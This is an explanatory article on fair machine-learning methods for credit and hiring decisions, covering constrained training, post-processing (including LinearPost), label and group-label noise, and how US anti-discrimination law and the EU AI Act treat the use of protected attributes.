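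The experiments used simpler versions of the algorithm than the idealised ones covered by the proofs. The table gives test results for a small neural network, averaged over 100 runs. On the census data, each of four overlapping groups had to receive positive predictions at a rate of at least 80% of the overall rate. On the records of criminal defendants, no group's true positive rate could exceed the overall rate by more than 5%.

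| Training | Census: error | Census: largest violation | Defendants: error | Defendants: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 15.6% | 0.075 | 35.3% | 0.046 |
| All data for both tasks | 15.6% | 0.011 | 35.3% | 0.038 |
| Separate halves | 16.9% | 0.005 | 37.8% | 0.004 |

On the defendants' data, the ordinary constraint had almost no effect because the unconstrained network's violation on its training data was already only 0.004, with an error of 21.6%. Using separate halves of the data reduced the test violation by about 90% but added 2.5 percentage points to the error, apparently mainly because the weights were fitted to half as many people. These networks were deliberately made larger than the data required so that they would overfit. On a fourth data set, which involved matching business records under constraints for 16 countries and for large and small businesses,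 using separate halves did not reduce the violation (0.072 against 0.073).

Deng and colleagues keep all the data together but change the loss. During training, their method subtracts a margin from the model's output for the correct answer, so the model has to be right by more than that margin. The margin is larger for rarer outcomes and for the smaller group within each outcome. This moves the decision boundary away from the people with the least data, leaving room for new cases that differ from the training examples. On the celebrity photographs, with a tolerance of 1%, the violation on test data was 2.8% instead of 20.3%.

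That improvement may be overstated, because the best settings for each method were chosen by its results on the test data, and the paper's own method has more settings to tune. The method also doesn't guarantee that the violation will stay below a given level, so a lender that uses it still needs to check the violation on held-out data.

### What each method guarantees

The table follows the analysis by Woodworth and colleagues and leaves out constants. For post-processing, n counts only the held-out records.

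| Method | Error | Gap for new applicants | Needs the group when deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-processing on held-out data | At most the original model's error plus its gap, plus √(ln(1/δ)/n) | Tolerance plus √(ln(1/δ)/(nP)) | Yes |
| Constrained training | Best fair model's error plus √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) | Tolerance plus √((d + ln(1/δ))/(nP)) | No |
| Two-step procedure | Best fair model's error plus √((d + ln(1/δ))/(nP)) | √(ln(1/δ)/(nP)) | Yes |

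The error bounds in the last two rows assume that training finds the best model in the class. The gap bounds for post-processing and the two-step procedure do not need this assumption, because the correction works from whatever decisions the model makes. If the model is poor, the lender loses accuracy but still gets a small gap.

### When the population changes

Every bound in the table assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the sample. If that population changes, a guarantee may or may not still hold, depending on what changed.

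If only the sizes of the groups change, the rates within each group stay the same, and so does the gap. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, show that the overall approval rate can still change, by at most the demographic-parity gap. If a lender approves 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, its overall rate falls from 80% towards 40% as group 1 makes up more of the applicants. They train classifiers to keep this overall rate stable across a range of group sizes.

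A recession might instead change the share of people who repay, and by different amounts in each group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assume that repayers in a group still look like earlier repayers in that group, and defaulters like earlier defaulters. True and false positive rates then stay the same, so a rule that met equalized odds or equal opportunity still does. Demographic parity can fail, because a group's approval rate is

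π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

where π is the share who would repay.

The lender in the introduction had true and false positive rates of 0.9 and 0.1 in group 0, and 0.7 and 0.3 in group 1. Half of each group would repay, and the lender approved half of each. If the share who would repay falls to 40% in group 0 only, the lender approves 42% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. If it falls to 40% in both groups, the approval rates are 42% and 46%. Identical changes in all groups can therefore break demographic parity, contrary to a remark by Asiaee and Aryan. Under their own theorem, parity is preserved only if the change in each group is inversely proportional to the difference between its true and false positive rates. That difference is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, so the share who would repay would have to fall twice as far in group 1.

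They also propose a correction that needs no new outcomes, which helps a lender that must wait a year or more to see who repays. It estimates each group's new repayment share from the features of recent applicants, adjusts the scores to match, and chooses new thresholds to restore demographic parity. On synthetic and partly synthetic data, it restored parity with little loss of accuracy.

The assumption behind these results fails if the features come to mean something different, for instance if people start taking out loans for other reasons. Then even true and false positive rates can change. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) responds with a worst-case audit that calculates the largest gap over all populations within a chosen distance of the sample. The result depends on that distance, and the lender cannot learn from past data how different next year's applicants will be. Regularly measuring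 the gap on recent outcomes is a more direct safeguard, though it detects a problem only after it has affected some people.

### When the labels are wrong

The guarantees also apply to outcomes as recorded, so a larger sample does not help if the records are wrong. Using predictions in place of outcomes has the same weakness. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) reports an experiment on income data in which a demographic-parity constraint removed the disparity in predicted outcomes but left about a third of the original disparity in true outcomes.

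A fairness constraint can sometimes undo the damage done by biased data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study data in which some positive cases from a disadvantaged group are missing or carry a negative label. Suppose group 0 has 2,000 loan applicants and group 1 has 1,000. In each group, the best rule approves half the applicants and is wrong about 20% of those it approves and 20% of those it refuses. Now suppose a random half of the repayers in group 1 are recorded as defaulters.

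| Group 1 | Would repay | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people the best rule approves | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| 500 people the best rule refuses | 100 | 50 | 450 |

Of the 500 people in group 1 who deserve approval, more are now recorded as defaulting than as repaying. Unconstrained training therefore produces a rule that refuses everyone in group 1. That rule makes 250 recorded errors in the group, compared with 350 for the best rule.

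With an equal-opportunity constraint, training recovers the best rule. The mislabelled people are a random half of the repayers, so the correctly labelled ones are still representative. The best rule approves 200 of the 250 recorded repayers in group 1, a true positive rate of 0.8. The rate in group 0 is the same, so the rule satisfies the constraint on the biased data. Refusing everyone in group 1 would also require refusing everyone in group 0, which would remove 100 recorded errors in group 1 but add 600 in group 0.

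Equalized odds does not work here because errors in the labels make the best rule violate it. On the biased records, that rule approves 300 of 750 apparent defaulters in group 1, a false positive rate of 0.4, while the rate in group 0 is 0.2. An auditor with the same records would report an equalized-odds gap of 0.2 for the rule, even though its true gap is zero.

In this example, the best rule approves half of each group whether or not the labels are wrong, so demographic parity still works, although Blum and Stangl write that it fails for mislabelled data too. Demographic parity does fail if the repayers are missing from the data instead of mislabelled. With half of group 1's repayers missing, the best rule approves only 300 of the remaining 750 people, or 40%. Equalized odds works in that case because the missing repayers do not affect the false positive rate.

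Post-processing can also recover the best rule if the lender has kept the scores. A model fitted to the biased records gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1 to the two halves of group 1, and 0.8 and 0.2 to the two halves of group 0. Thresholds of 0.25 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 0 satisfy equal opportunity and produce the right decisions.

Blum and Stangl's theorem has demanding conditions. The two groups must have the same true share of positives, and the best rule must have the same error rate in both, with its errors spread evenly. The bias must affect positive cases in the disadvantaged group at random, regardless of their features. Data must be unlimited, and training must find the best model. The disadvantaged group must also be small enough, and the outcomes predictable enough. If that group makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time,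 the result holds for any amount of such bias short of losing all the group's positive cases.

The condition on equal shares is the hardest to defend in lending, where repayment rates often differ between groups. In the example, the records show that 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 repaid. The records would look the same if group 1 really repaid half as often, and the constraint would then make the lender's decisions less accurate. To tell the two cases apart, the lender needs evidence outside the records, such as an independent check of how a sample of the loans turned out.

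## Deciding when the group is unknown

A lender that does not know applicants' groups when it decides, or is not allowed to use them, cannot apply a separate threshold to each group. If some of its past records include the group, it can still use them to build an attribute-blind rule.

The score is no longer enough for this purpose. In the invented population below, 300 applicants are in group 0 and 700 are in group 1. Within each row, both groups repay at the same rate.

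| Score | Area | Applicants | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | South | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| 0.3 | South | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 0.3 | North | 250 | 225 | 25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender decides correctly for 75% of applicants, but it approves 17% of group 0 and 64% of group 1. Suppose it wants demographic parity and uses only the score. It can choose one approval probability for applicants with a score of 0.8 and another for those with a score of 0.3. High scores are more common in group 1, so the groups' approval rates are equal only if every applicant has the same chance of a loan, regardless of score. Accuracy is then at most 55%.

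The area does not improve the prediction of repayment, but 90% of northern applicants belong to group 0, compared with 10% of southern ones. If the lender approves everyone with a score of 0.8 and a random two thirds of the northern applicants, it approves two thirds of each group and makes the right decision for 68.3% of applicants.

Hardt and colleagues' proof that a Bayes-optimal score is sufficient does not apply here, because it relies on exchanging features only among people with the same group and score. If the rule cannot use the group, features would have to be exchanged among everyone with the same score, which would mix the groups' features and change each group's approval rate.

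### The best attribute-blind rule

When the group is unknown, the best fair classifier uses the probability of group membership given the features, as Menon and Williamson showed in *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018). For demographic parity, it compares the score with a threshold that depends on this probability.

In the earlier example of constrained training, group 0 made up 30% of applicants and group 1 made up 70%, with a price of 0.06 on group 0's excess approvals. An approval then cost an extra 0.14 in group 0 and −0.06 in group 1, which led to thresholds of 0.57 and 0.47. For an applicant who belongs to group 0 with probability q, the expected extra cost is

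0.14q − 0.06(1 − q) = 0.2q − 0.06

so the lender should approve the applicant if

score > (1 + 0.2q − 0.06)/2 = 0.47 + 0.1q

Each applicant's threshold is the average of the two group thresholds, weighted by the probabilities of membership. If q is the probability of belonging to group 0, the threshold is 0.55 at q = 0.8 and 0.48 at q = 0.1. If two applicants with these probabilities both score 0.52, the lender refuses the first and approves the second. At q = 0.3, group 0's share of all applicants, the threshold is the uncorrected 0.50, so the correction does not affect people whose features reveal nothing about their group.

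For equal opportunity, the correction is multiplicative instead of additive, according to *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), a preprint of the same work. In the notation used earlier for group-specific thresholds, the lender approves when

score > 1 / (2 + t · [(1 − u)/m₁ − u/m₀])

where u is the probability that a person with these features belongs to group 0, given that the person would repay. The lender can estimate u from repayers alone. If u is 0 or 1, the formula gives the two group thresholds.

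Training can produce the same kind of rule. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), which covers several protected attributes at once, weights each error according to the person's features. For the applicant with a threshold of 0.55, approving a defaulter has a weight of 0.55 and refusing a repayer has a weight of 0.45. The reductions approach produces such a rule without explicitly estimating q. It applies a charge to each training example according to the person's actual group, but a blind model has to treat people with the same features alike, so for them the charges average out to 0.2q − 0.06.

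### LinearPost step by step

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, give a post-processing method for blind rules, called LinearPost. It also works for attribute-aware rules, overlapping groups and decisions with more than two outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision under demographic parity, the steps are:

1. On labelled records, train one model for the score and another for the probability of belonging to each group. Neither needs a fairness constraint.
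2. If the tolerance is small, calibrate the group model on further labelled records.
3. Take a fresh sample of applicants, whose outcomes and groups may be unknown. Give each applicant i an unknown approval probability πᵢ and solve the linear program

   minimise the average of πᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + (1 − πᵢ)sᵢ

   subject to |average of (gᵢₐ/pₐ) · πᵢ − c| ≤ α/2 for every group a

Here sᵢ is the score, gᵢₐ is the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to group a, pₐ is the average of gᵢₐ, and α is the tolerance. The solver also chooses c, a central approval rate. If every group's approval rate is within α/2 of c, no two groups' rates differ by more than α.
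4. The solver also returns a dual value for each group's constraint. Convert these values into one threshold tₐ per group, and discard the πᵢ.
5. Add tiny random noise to a new applicant's score to break ties. Approve the applicant if the score is at least the average of the tₐ, weighted by the applicant's probabilities of belonging to each group.

In the example with two areas, the thresholds are about 0.27 for group 0 and 0.60 for group 1. The threshold for a northern applicant is therefore 0.9 · 0.27 + 0.1 · 0.60, or about 0.30, which is exactly the northern applicants' score. The noise then decides which two thirds of them get a loan. (Xian and Zhao's printed formula for tₐ has the weights for approval and refusal the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the method should derive the threshold from the costs of the two decisions.)

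For equalized odds, the group model has to estimate the probability of each combination of group and outcome. A lender can train a single model to estimate these probabilities and calculate the score from them.

Xian and Zhao prove that LinearPost finds the best attribute-blind rule within the tolerance if both models give the true probabilities. Any rule that uses only the features assigns an approval probability to each set of features, so the linear program covers all such rules. At the optimum, the rule chooses the decision with the lower expected loss after adding the groups' fairness adjustments. This determines every decision except ties, which the noise removes. In their experiments, the noise can raise the error by at most 0.01 percentage points.

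An inaccurate score reduces accuracy without affecting the fairness gap, but an inaccurate group model can affect both. If ε measures the group model's error and α is the fairness tolerance, the gap is at most α + ε and the extra loss is at most 2ε/(α + ε). With ε = 0.01, the bound on the extra loss is 0.18 at a tolerance of 0.1, but it rises to 1 at a tolerance of 0.01, which guarantees nothing. Xian and Zhao construct cases in which the loss grows this way, up to a constant factor, so very small tolerances are risky for a lender with a weak group model.

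### Why the group model must be multicalibrated

To calculate a group's approval rate, LinearPost adds up the approved people's estimated probabilities of belonging to that group, instead of counting the group's approved members. If these estimates are wrong for the people it approves, the calculated approval rates are wrong too.

Suppose the group model in the example assigns everyone a probability of 0.3 of belonging to group 0. This is calibrated, since 30% of applicants belong to that group. A threshold of 0.5 approves 500 people, so the program calculates that 150 of them belong to group 0, which is half of the group's 300 members. It also calculates that half of group 1 is approved, so it finds no gap. Only 50 of the 500 actually belong to group 0, and the true gap is 48 percentage points.

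The estimates have to be right on average among people with the same score and the same estimated membership. Xian and Zhao prove that this condition, a form of multicalibration, is enough to keep the final rule within the tolerance. A model that estimates a 0.1 chance of membership for everyone with a score of 0.8, and 0.5 for everyone with a score of 0.3, meets the condition although it ignores the area. The program then calculates the approval rates correctly, but it can only achieve parity by giving everyone the same chance of approval. A multicalibrated group model can therefore guarantee fairness and still greatly reduce accuracy. In Xian and Zhao's experiments, ordinary calibration often improved the fairness or accuracy of the final rule, but not consistently.

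Sampling error also adds to the gap. As with ordinary post-processing, the bound on how much it adds does not depend on how complex the two models are. But the bound takes the models as given, and training a complex group model requires enough labelled data of its own.

The lender also has to repeat the calculation whenever it wants to lend more or less strictly, because moving the final thresholds can reopen the gap. The need to recalculate comes partly from blind rules themselves. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) shows that the best fair rule for a stricter lender can approve someone whom the best fair rule for a more lenient lender refuses. When that happens, no single fair score gives the best decisions at every threshold.

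### The objection that blind rules use proxies

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) argue that a lender who wants equal approval rates does better to use the group openly than to train a blind rule to equalize them. When other features are correlated with the group, a blind rule treats the groups differently through those features. In one of their experiments, a classifier used hair length as a proxy for gender (described by Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, 2022).

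In the example with two areas, the 25 people in group 0 who live in the south and have a score of 0.3 gain nothing from the correction, while the 25 people in group 1 with the same score in the north now have a two-thirds chance of a loan. If the southern applicants' score were 0.35 instead, the best blind rule would still refuse them, and so would favour northern members of group 0 over southern members who are more likely to repay. Group-specific thresholds never reverse the order within a group in this way. Divol and Gaucher prove that the best blind prediction under demographic parity does not always preserve this order.

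The blind rule is also less accurate in this example. A lender that knows the groups can approve everyone with a score of 0.8 and 57% of the group 0 members with a score of 0.3. It then approves 64% of each group and decides correctly for 69.3% of applicants, compared with 68.3% under the blind rule. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) proves that, without a fairness constraint and with unlimited data, separate classifiers for each group never do worse for the worst-served group than one blind classifier. With limited data, each classifier has fewer people to learn from, so the advantage can disappear.

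Proxies can also create bad incentives. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses a blind rule that equalises decisions between men and women by favouring subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over machine learning. Although meant to help women, the rule puts women in machine learning at a disadvantage and risks reinforcing the pattern it was supposed to counteract.

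Lohaus and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour in neural networks. They trained networks to classify photographs of celebrities and penalised unequal rates of positive decisions, using 72 pairs of target and protected attributes and twelve penalty weights for each pair. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the protected attribute from the network's last layer. This accuracy tended to rise with the penalty weight in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. In one case, the classifier predicted sex with 98% accuracy.

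A network could contain this information without using it. Lohaus and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network with an extra output that predicts the group, and added a multiple of this output to the ordinary score. On some tasks, this network's decisions closely matched those of the penalised networks. They could also identify people whom a penalised network rejected but would have accepted with a different apparent gender. They do not expect the same from methods that remove group information from the network's internal representation, though those methods usually lose more accuracy.

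### Replies to the objection

The main reply is that the lender may have no choice. Divol and Gaucher note that the law may prohibit direct use of the group, or the information may be missing at the time of decision. The relevant alternative is then an uncorrected model, and the comparison with group-specific thresholds no longer matters. (Whether a lender may lawfully use an estimate of the group is a separate question.)

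The loss of accuracy can also be small. On the celebrity photographs, where the group model predicted sex correctly 98% of the time, the blind rule with the extra output performed almost as well as group-specific thresholds. But a blind rule that identifies the group this reliably is very close to a rule that uses the group openly. With perfect group estimates, the blind rule applies the ordinary group thresholds, so the reversals within groups are mainly a problem when the features reveal the group only partly.

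*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) argues that reducing disparities does not always require lowering utility. It finds that in most reasonable settings, a classifier with a smaller difference in selection rates exists, and that practical search methods sometimes reduce the difference on new data without lowering utility. However, finding such a classifier is computationally intractable in general. The result also does not settle whether a rule that uses the group would be better still.

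None of these replies removes the concern about proxies. LinearPost at least keeps the group estimate separate from the score, so the lender can see which features the estimate depends on and how many people in each group the correction leaves worse off. Both are much harder to check in a network trained with a penalty.

### Wrong group labels

Even a lender that can use the group when deciding may have errors in its past records. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study what happens if the lender computes the equalized-odds correction from faulty records but then applies it to people's true groups. They prove that the correction does not widen the gap in either error rate under two conditions:

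- Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the recorded group are unrelated to the model's decisions.
- For each outcome, the shares of wrong records in the two groups add up to at most 1, and neither share equals 1.

In the yes-or-no example from the section on thresholds, the model's true positive rates are 0.60 and 0.90. If a random 20% of the group records are wrong, the rates by recorded group are 0.66 and 0.84, so the measured gap is 0.18 instead of 0.30. The lender therefore makes a milder correction, keeping 79.6% of group 1's acceptances instead of 68.5%. A gap of 0.11 remains between the true groups. The average error is 23.9%, compared with 26.0% after a correction based on accurate records and 20% with no correction.

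Awasthi and colleagues prove that the noise never makes the corrected rule less accurate when every combination of group and outcome is equally common, as in this population. In their other experiments, the noise usually didn't reduce accuracy either, and when it did, the loss tended to be negligible.

The first condition is plausible if, for instance, the lender guesses race from surnames while its model uses income. It is much less plausible if the guess and the model rely on the same features. The second condition fails if most records in both groups are wrong, and the correction then pushes the groups in the wrong direction. Awasthi and colleagues show that the correction can widen the gap if the first condition is violated even moderately, or the second even minimally. They advise against the correction if either condition is likely to fail.

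### Private group labels

Lenders can also collect group labels that are deliberately wrong some of the time. Under randomised response, each applicant reports their true group with a known probability and another group otherwise, so nobody can be sure of any one person's group. With two groups and a privacy level ε, the probability of a true report is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This is 80% at ε = 1.39 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1, where a report reveals very little about the applicant's group.

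In the setting studied by Mozannar and colleagues, the lender has only these reports, even when it makes decisions. If 80% of the reports are true in the yes-or-no example, ordinary post-processing equalises the rates between the reported groups exactly. A gap of 0.17 remains between the true groups, which an audit that uses the reports would not detect.

A model that does not use the reported group avoids this problem. Mozannar and colleagues prove that such a model has a gap of exactly zero between the reported groups if and only if it has none between the true groups. A gap above zero looks smaller than it is, but the lender can work out its true size because it knows how often reports are false. They use this to adapt the two-step procedure:

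1. On half of the data, train a blind model with the reductions approach, treating the reported groups as if they were true.
2. On the other half, measure the model's error rates by reported group and solve for the true rates. In the example, the equations 0.66 = 0.8x + 0.2y and 0.84 = 0.2x + 0.8y give true positive rates of x = 0.60 and y = 0.90.
3. Choose approval probabilities for each reported group so that the error rates are equal in the true groups. Each true group is a known mixture of reports, so this is still a linear program.

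In the example, the lender keeps all acceptances in reported group 0 and 53% of those in reported group 1. It also approves 6.1% of the refusals in reported group 0. Both true groups then have a false positive rate of 0.135 and a true positive rate of 0.563. The error is 28.6%, 2.6 percentage points higher than when the lender uses the true groups.

Privacy increases the amount of data the lender needs. In the example, the gap between the reported groups is 0.6 times the true gap, so measuring the true one with the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many records. At ε = 0.1 it takes about 400 times as many. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) instead treats the randomisation as pre-processing and optimises it to reduce unfairness in the data.

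### When only some people report their group

If reporting is voluntary, some records will have no group label. Mozannar and colleagues suggest fitting the model to all the records but updating the multipliers only from the labelled ones. The bound on the error depends on the total number of records, and the bound on the gap depends on the number with a group label. For equalized odds and a blind model, the method works if the decision to report depends only on a person's group and outcome. If people with stronger applications are more willing to report, the measured gap can be wrong however many records there are.

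The lender could instead estimate the missing groups, for example from surnames and addresses. For equalized odds, it needs the probability of group membership given both the features and the outcome, because the probability given the features alone generally leads to biased estimates of the gap. It can then estimate a group's true positive rate by weighting each repayer by the probability of belonging to that group.

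If applicants' groups are never known at decision time, the lender can use LinearPost in place of the second step. The lender can train the group model on the people who reported their group, provided that, among people with the same features, the chance of reporting doesn't depend on group. Measuring the gap requires a different condition, and data that meet one condition may not meet the other.

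## What the law allows at each stage

A lender can use the group attribute at three stages: to measure the fairness gap, to build the rule (by training under a constraint or computing thresholds), and to decide about each applicant. Every method needs the attribute to measure the gap. Constrained training also needs it to build the rule, but needs it for decisions only if the model takes the group as an input. Group-specific thresholds, corrected yes-or-no decisions and the two-step procedure need it at all three stages. LinearPost, the blind correction, decides with an estimate of each applicant's group instead of the actual group.

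### Two theories of discrimination

American law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, even for a benevolent reason. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately disadvantages one group without sufficient justification.

The second theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black employees of a power plant challenged a rule that reserved better jobs for people with a high school diploma or certain test scores. According to Justia's summary, the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court still ruled for the employees, because the requirements excluded more Black workers and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

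A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. First the plaintiff shows that a practice disadvantages a group, then the defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the need equally well. In 1991, Congress wrote a version of this test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law on employment discrimination.

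Courts mostly compare rates of positive decisions, so the legal measure is closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. The rule that met equal opportunity in the introductory example approved 75% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, so equal true positive rates are no defence against a disparate impact claim.

### Separate cut-offs in hiring

US law is unusually clear that employers may not use group-specific thresholds in hiring. In the 1980s, many state employment offices ranked job seekers on a federal aptitude test only against others of the same race. Congress ended this practice in 1991 with section 703(l) of Title VII, which was still in force in December 2026. The section forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids them to "otherwise alter the results",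 which would cover randomly reversing some of a model's decisions in one group.

A plaintiff could still challenge a separate cut-off as ordinary disparate treatment even if a court accepted an employer's argument that a model that scores CVs is not a test. Section 703(l) does not mention age or disability, which other statutes cover.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed New Haven's decision to discard the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Much of the legal case for constrained training relies on this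 distinction between designing a test and changing its results.

### Separate cut-offs in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. A lender that sets a higher threshold for one race or sex openly treats applicants differently on a prohibited ground. Age is a partial exception, because the statute allows statistically sound scoring systems to consider it.

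Meursault and colleagues called the legality of group-specific thresholds unclear, but they defined their groups by neighbourhood income, which ECOA does not protect. Thresholds that vary by neighbourhood income are not disparate treatment on their face, but they could become so if the lender chose the neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race.

Lenders could previously also use race openly through special purpose credit programmes, which ECOA exempts. These programmes serve people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under ECOA, amended them to remove most of this option (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Since July 21, 2026, for-profit lenders have not been allowed to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for such a programme.

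Even measuring the gap can be difficult. Regulation B requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants about race and sex for monitoring, but generally forbids other lenders from asking unless they are testing their own compliance. Many lenders therefore estimate applicants' groups from surnames and addresses. Commenters on the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep doing this. It declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved.

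### Whether training differs from deciding

An attribute-blind model gives two applicants with the same features the same decision, whatever their group. Defenders of constrained training argue that the model therefore treats nobody differently because of race, even though its developers considered race when they designed it. Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that developers can take race into account in many ways, some of which discriminate against nobody. On this view, a court should ask for a special justification only after finding that a particular method discriminates. Hellman goes further and argues that the law sometimes allows an algorithm to use race itself, for instance to determine which other features to rely on.

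Other scholars assume that fairness methods are a form of affirmative action. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, concludes that the law leaves some room for them. But Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts may reject most such methods, because courts had already ruled against giving race a fixed numerical weight in university admissions. They see a better legal basis in government contracting cases, where courts allowed numerical remedies for an institution's own past discrimination. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard strengthened their warning.

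The objection from Lipton and colleagues that blind rules use proxies also matters legally. As of December 2026, the official commentary on the amended Regulation B still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. A lender that trains a model to approve more people from one group arguably intends to advantage that group.

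A lender's legal exposure probably depends on the method. LinearPost is the hardest to defend, because its final rule contains an explicit estimate of each applicant's group. A lender using constrained training can argue that its rule contains no such estimate, but this defence is weak if the features reveal the group almost perfectly. It is strongest when the features are only weakly related to the group and the constraint mainly stops the model from underusing informative features. *Ricci* supports the general idea of fair design, but it concerned a written exam, and the Court did not consider a model trained to produce particular rates in each group.

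### The search for less discriminatory models

A lender can also use the group attribute only to compare finished models. It trains many blind models with different features, settings or random starting points, measures each one's accuracy and each group's approval rate on held-out data, and chooses a model with good accuracy and a small gap in approval rates between groups.

Suppose the first model is 80.0% accurate and approves 60% of group 0 and 42% of group 1. A second model is 79.9% accurate and approves 58% and 49%. Under a disparate-impact test, a plaintiff could argue that the lender should have used the second model because it serves the lender's needs as well. A third model that approves 55% and 54% but is only 77% accurate would be a weaker example, because the lender could reply that the loss of accuracy is too large. Proposing group-specific thresholds as an alternative would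 not help the plaintiff if the lender could not lawfully adopt them.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies should have a legal duty to carry out this search. Many different models usually predict about equally well, they reason, so a company that stops at the first good one may be causing a disparity for no benefit. Because the search is intractable in general, such a duty could require only a reasonable effort. The lender should also confirm the result on fresh data, as with any model chosen for its small gap.

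Until July 2026, Regulation B gave lenders a reason to search. Its commentary stated that a practice with a discriminatory effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably achieve as well. The federal government has since removed most of its own pressure:

- On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) states that it directs all agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review pending cases. It also has the Attorney General examine whether federal authority overrides state laws of this kind, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.
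- In spring 2026, the CFPB told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the report).
- On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published the rule that deletes the old test and states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability. It took effect on July 21.
- In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported.

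The CFPB bases its rule on the wording of ECOA, which lacks the references to effects that the Supreme Court found in other discrimination laws. It also objects to the search for fairer models, arguing that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design policies and may push them to balance outcomes by race. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in May with three other plaintiffs, denies that looking for fairer models means treating similar people differently. This is persuasive for a search among blind models, where the lender applies the same rule to everyone, but less so if the lender keeps adjusting the models until the approval rates match.

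Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that lenders pay to test and improve their models. They allege that the rule removes their clients' main incentive to hire them and that they have already lost work because of it. They have an interest in the case, but they would also be among the first to notice a fall in demand. An anonymous commenter quoted in the CFPB's rule expected little change in banks' compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs can still sue. Both claims could be true if banks keep their compliance staff but commission fewer searches.

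The remaining incentive depends on the product. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so mortgage lenders still face such claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule is likely to affect credit cards, personal loans and car finance most. State law can still apply to these products, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. In employment, neither the order nor the agencies can repeal Title VII, so an employer that refuses a less discriminatory alternative can still lose a private lawsuit.

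The courts may strike down the rule on credit. Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that a second group of plaintiffs sued on October 29, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. In the meantime, ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

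### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and some other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list, so a lender can use them under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them) to process sensitive data for bias correction. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and AI systems that are not high-risk. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and all of these conditions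 apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, which only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may have.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
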